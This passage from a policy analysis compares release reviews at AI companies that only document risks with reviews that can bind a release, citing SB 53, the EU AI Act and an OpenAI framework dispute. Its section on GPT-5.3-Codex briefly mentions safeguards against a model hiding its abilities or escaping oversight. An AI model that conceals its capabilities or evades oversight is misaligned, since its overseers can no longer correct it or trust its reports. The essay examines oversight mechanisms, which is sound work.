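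The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. This is the more important result for release reviews because it shows that better reports changed what the plants did.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. It also took place under a regulator that could punish severe polluters, even by closing plants, so a truthful report had consequences. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same team, describes another experiment in Gujarat that doubled the inspection rate at some plants. Compliance rose only slightly, perhaps because the regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random, and these found fewer extreme violators than the inspections it targeted itself.

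Pollution is also easier to check than most risks from AI, because engineers who measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar readings, while experts may disagree about whether a model could help someone make a weapon. We are highly confident that similar arrangements make audits of measurable things more accurate, and moderately confident that they would change AI releases if someone with power acted on the results.

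AI companies mostly keep control over outside testing. OpenAI arranges it when it judges that a model warrants it and suitable testers are available. An earlier version of California's AI safety law, SB 53, would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a State Assembly analysis, but the final version does not. OpenAI has since supported two California bills, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. Such standards would help, but if companies still choose and pay their auditors, they will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

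### Designs for ethics boards

Schuett and colleagues identify five choices in designing an ethics board: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process (including whether its decisions bind the company), and resources. IMD, a business school, describes a common design in which a company's leaders appoint mostly outside advisers and choose what to ask them about the company's plans.

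Northeastern University set up a more independent kind of board. According to TechTarget, organisations apply to have its members review their products, in a process similar to research ethics approval. Companies do not pick the members, but a company with a doubtful product can avoid review by not applying, whereas a medical researcher who needs approval has to apply.

OpenAI's safety committee has much more power than either board, but it may have too few resources to use that power well. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff to check what executives reported.

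A stronger design would combine the best parts of all three. An outside body would choose the board's members and pay them from a fund that companies pay into. Every product in a listed category would automatically go to the board and need its approval to launch. The board would also need its own testers. Nobody has tested this combination, and companies would give up a lot of control under it, so most will probably accept it only if a law or a major customer requires it.

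### Checking that teams keep their promises

Reviewers often approve a product with conditions, but by the time the conditions apply, the team has already launched and has less reason to cooperate. The conference authors who dropped their concessions and the surgical teams who skipped the end of the checklist were in a similar position.

As in Gujarat, a company could check only a random sample. Each quarter, someone outside the team could test a fifth of all conditions. A team that ignored five conditions would then have about a 67% chance of being caught on at least one. That may be enough if the consequence is serious, such as suspending the product.

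An approval can also specify when it expires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second set of rules published in May 2026, commits the company to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. For the hiring software, one condition would be a customer turning off the human check. Confidence that follow-up changes outcomes is low to moderate, because the evidence shows that people drop promises nobody checks but does not measure how much checking would help at an AI company.

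### What SB 53 and the EU AI Act make binding

Until 2026, an AI company that broke its own safety framework mainly risked bad publicity. That January, California's SB 53 made following the framework a legal duty (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

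These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework. They must publish any material change to it within 30 days, with a reason, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. They may not mislead the public about whether they are following the framework. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the state's Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate.

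SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, but it lets each company decide what to promise. A company could set a very high threshold for danger, or set a lower one, then raise it and publish its reason afterwards. The penalty is also small, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. According to the California Legislature's analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company required to have a framework. The experiments on weak penalties suggest that some executives might treat the penalty as the price of breaking the law, although a lawsuit would also take up their time and damage their reputation.

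The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and companies can show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign accept more specific duties than SB 53 imposes. They must justify their criteria for acceptable risk and complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market. If the risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards and reassess the risk. At least once a year, they must also record where they broke their own framework and plan how to prevent further breaches.

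The EU's AI Office gets the unredacted framework, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, access models and order recalls. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall order is close to a right to stop, although it comes after release. Regulators also need enough experts to use these powers. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

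Company ethics staff have said that a lawyer's opinion could override executives, and studies of corporate codes link enforcement to somewhat better conduct. We have moderate confidence that outside enforcement changes decisions when the duty is clear and the penalty is serious. We have low confidence that SB 53 or the AI Act has already changed a release, because both are so new.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

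An early dispute under SB 53 was about the wording of a table. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it stated in the system card that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. Its safeguards included monitoring and limits on who could use advanced abilities, according to Fortune (2026). The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out separate safeguards, which its framework required in case the model acted against its developers' wishes, for example by hiding its abilities.

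OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law and called its framework's wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but OpenAI acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Calvin did not think the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

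The Preparedness Framework gives some support to both sides. Its table of thresholds describes the risk in one column and lists the safeguards in another. The condition about autonomy is in the risk column, which supports OpenAI's reading. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against a misaligned model before "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy, which fits the critics' reading better. Even on that reading, the requirement concerns use inside the company, so whether OpenAI violated it would depend on how widely its own staff were using the model.

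SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking the framework, so a court might have to decide what the table means. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The model was already on sale, so the law had given the critics a basis for complaint but had not delayed the release.

### Whether liability makes companies promise less

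A company's lawyers may advise it not to make promises it could be fined for breaking. OpenAI's two frameworks are a useful test of this, because the company published the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before SB 53 became law, and wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the California and EU rules.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident |
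| Risks covered | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cybersecurity, four kinds of weapon, manipulation, loss of control |
| Model at the highest level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No halt rule, but no release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Use inside the company | Covers major internal AI agents and some models still in development | Covers some risks of models escaping oversight |
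| Outside experts | Test models when OpenAI judges it necessary and feasible | "May" give advice |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the older one. That criticism is fair about the halt rule, the promise most likely to cost OpenAI money. It is weaker about outside experts, because the older framework also left OpenAI plenty of discretion. The newer document is broader in other respects, since it applies to much smaller disasters and brings back manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework.

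OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires. The halt rule is therefore still a public promise, but breaking it probably no longer violates the legal framework. OpenAI might still be liable, since SB 53 separately forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

Liability seems to have led OpenAI to separate its most expensive promise from its legal duties rather than to promise less overall. One company's documents can't prove the motive, and OpenAI may have just wanted a document that matched the laws' definitions. A broader test would compare how promises changed at companies above and below SB 53's revenue limit, but the comparison would be rough because METR counted only twelve developers with published safety policies. Lawmakers could avoid much of the problem by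 requiring minimum promises, including what a company must do when a model reaches the highest level of danger.

### Publishing the results

Publication can make a bad decision more damaging to a company, because customers, journalists and competitors see it. In 2018 researchers published the error rates of software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that identified people's gender from photographs. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the three companies' products again and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. The rates for the same group were 31% at Amazon and 23% at Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

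The study had no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so it could not compare their progress with the other three companies'. But those three companies' improvements were large and affected the group the first audit had highlighted. Outsiders had also chosen the test and published a simple number that anyone could compare across companies.

The evidence that companies' reports about themselves change outcomes is weaker. Ontario's hospitals published checklist compliance rates of at least 98%, but deaths did not clearly fall. Publishing its rules and its account of GPT-5.3-Codex did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model, although the Midas Project could not have made its complaint without both. Confidence is moderate that specific results from outside testers change outcomes, and low that companies' own summaries do.

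### The costs of a strong gate

A review that can stop products will sometimes stop good ones. Even when stopping a product is the right decision, it delays the benefits as well as the harms. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* warns that heavier monitoring will reduce profit margins, make customers wait longer and make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. A large company can afford a permanent review staff more easily than a small one.

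Some false alarms come from tests that are too small. Suppose the hiring software overlooks 10% of qualified applicants in every age group, and the company postpones a launch if the measured rate is more than two percentage points higher for older applicants. If testers use 500 qualified applicants from each group, the software will fail about 15% of the time by chance. Software that overlooks 13% of older applicants and 10% of others will pass about 31% of the time. With 5,000 applicants in each group, the fair product would almost never fail. A company that lets a threshold stop a launch should therefore also pay for a test large enough to justify relying on the result.

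Teams also have more reason to avoid a strong gate. A manager might call a launch an experiment, divide it into small updates or let a partner release the product first. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses some of these tactics by covering major changes to how people can use an existing model and small updates that unexpectedly make a model much more capable. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. A company can also check its list of launches against its list of reviews every month and ask about any product with no review listed.

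### One release under two reviews

Suppose 20,000 qualified people over 50 will apply through the hiring software each year. Eight weeks before launch, a large test shows that it overlooks 15% of qualified applicants over 50, compared with 10% of younger ones. Both reviews below start with this product and this fault.

| Stage | Review that documents | Review that binds |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The manager writes that the product "sorts CVs" | Any product that ranks applicants goes to full assessment |
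| Design | The team promises to "monitor fairness" | A reviewer approves a maximum gap of two points, and a larger gap postpones the launch |
| Testing | The team's own engineers find the five-point gap | Testers whom the team did not choose find the same gap |
| Decision | The manager lists the gap as a known limitation and launches on time | The launch waits two months while the team reduces the gap to 1.5 points |
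| Follow-up | Customers promise that a recruiter will read low-ranked applications | The reviewer checks usage records, and customers who skip this step lose access |

Both companies have a complete file, and the reviewers at both know about the gap. Under the first review, the software overlooks about 1,000 more qualified older applicants a year than it would if it treated both age groups alike. Under the second, that excess is about 300. The second company loses two months of sales because of its review, and perhaps a few customers who would not wait.

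If the first test had shown a gap of one point, both companies would have launched on time. Their results would also be the same for a harm that nobody tested, such as rejecting people who had taken time off work because of illness. And if the chief executive can waive the two-point limit in the last week without giving a reason, the second company may release the same software as the first.
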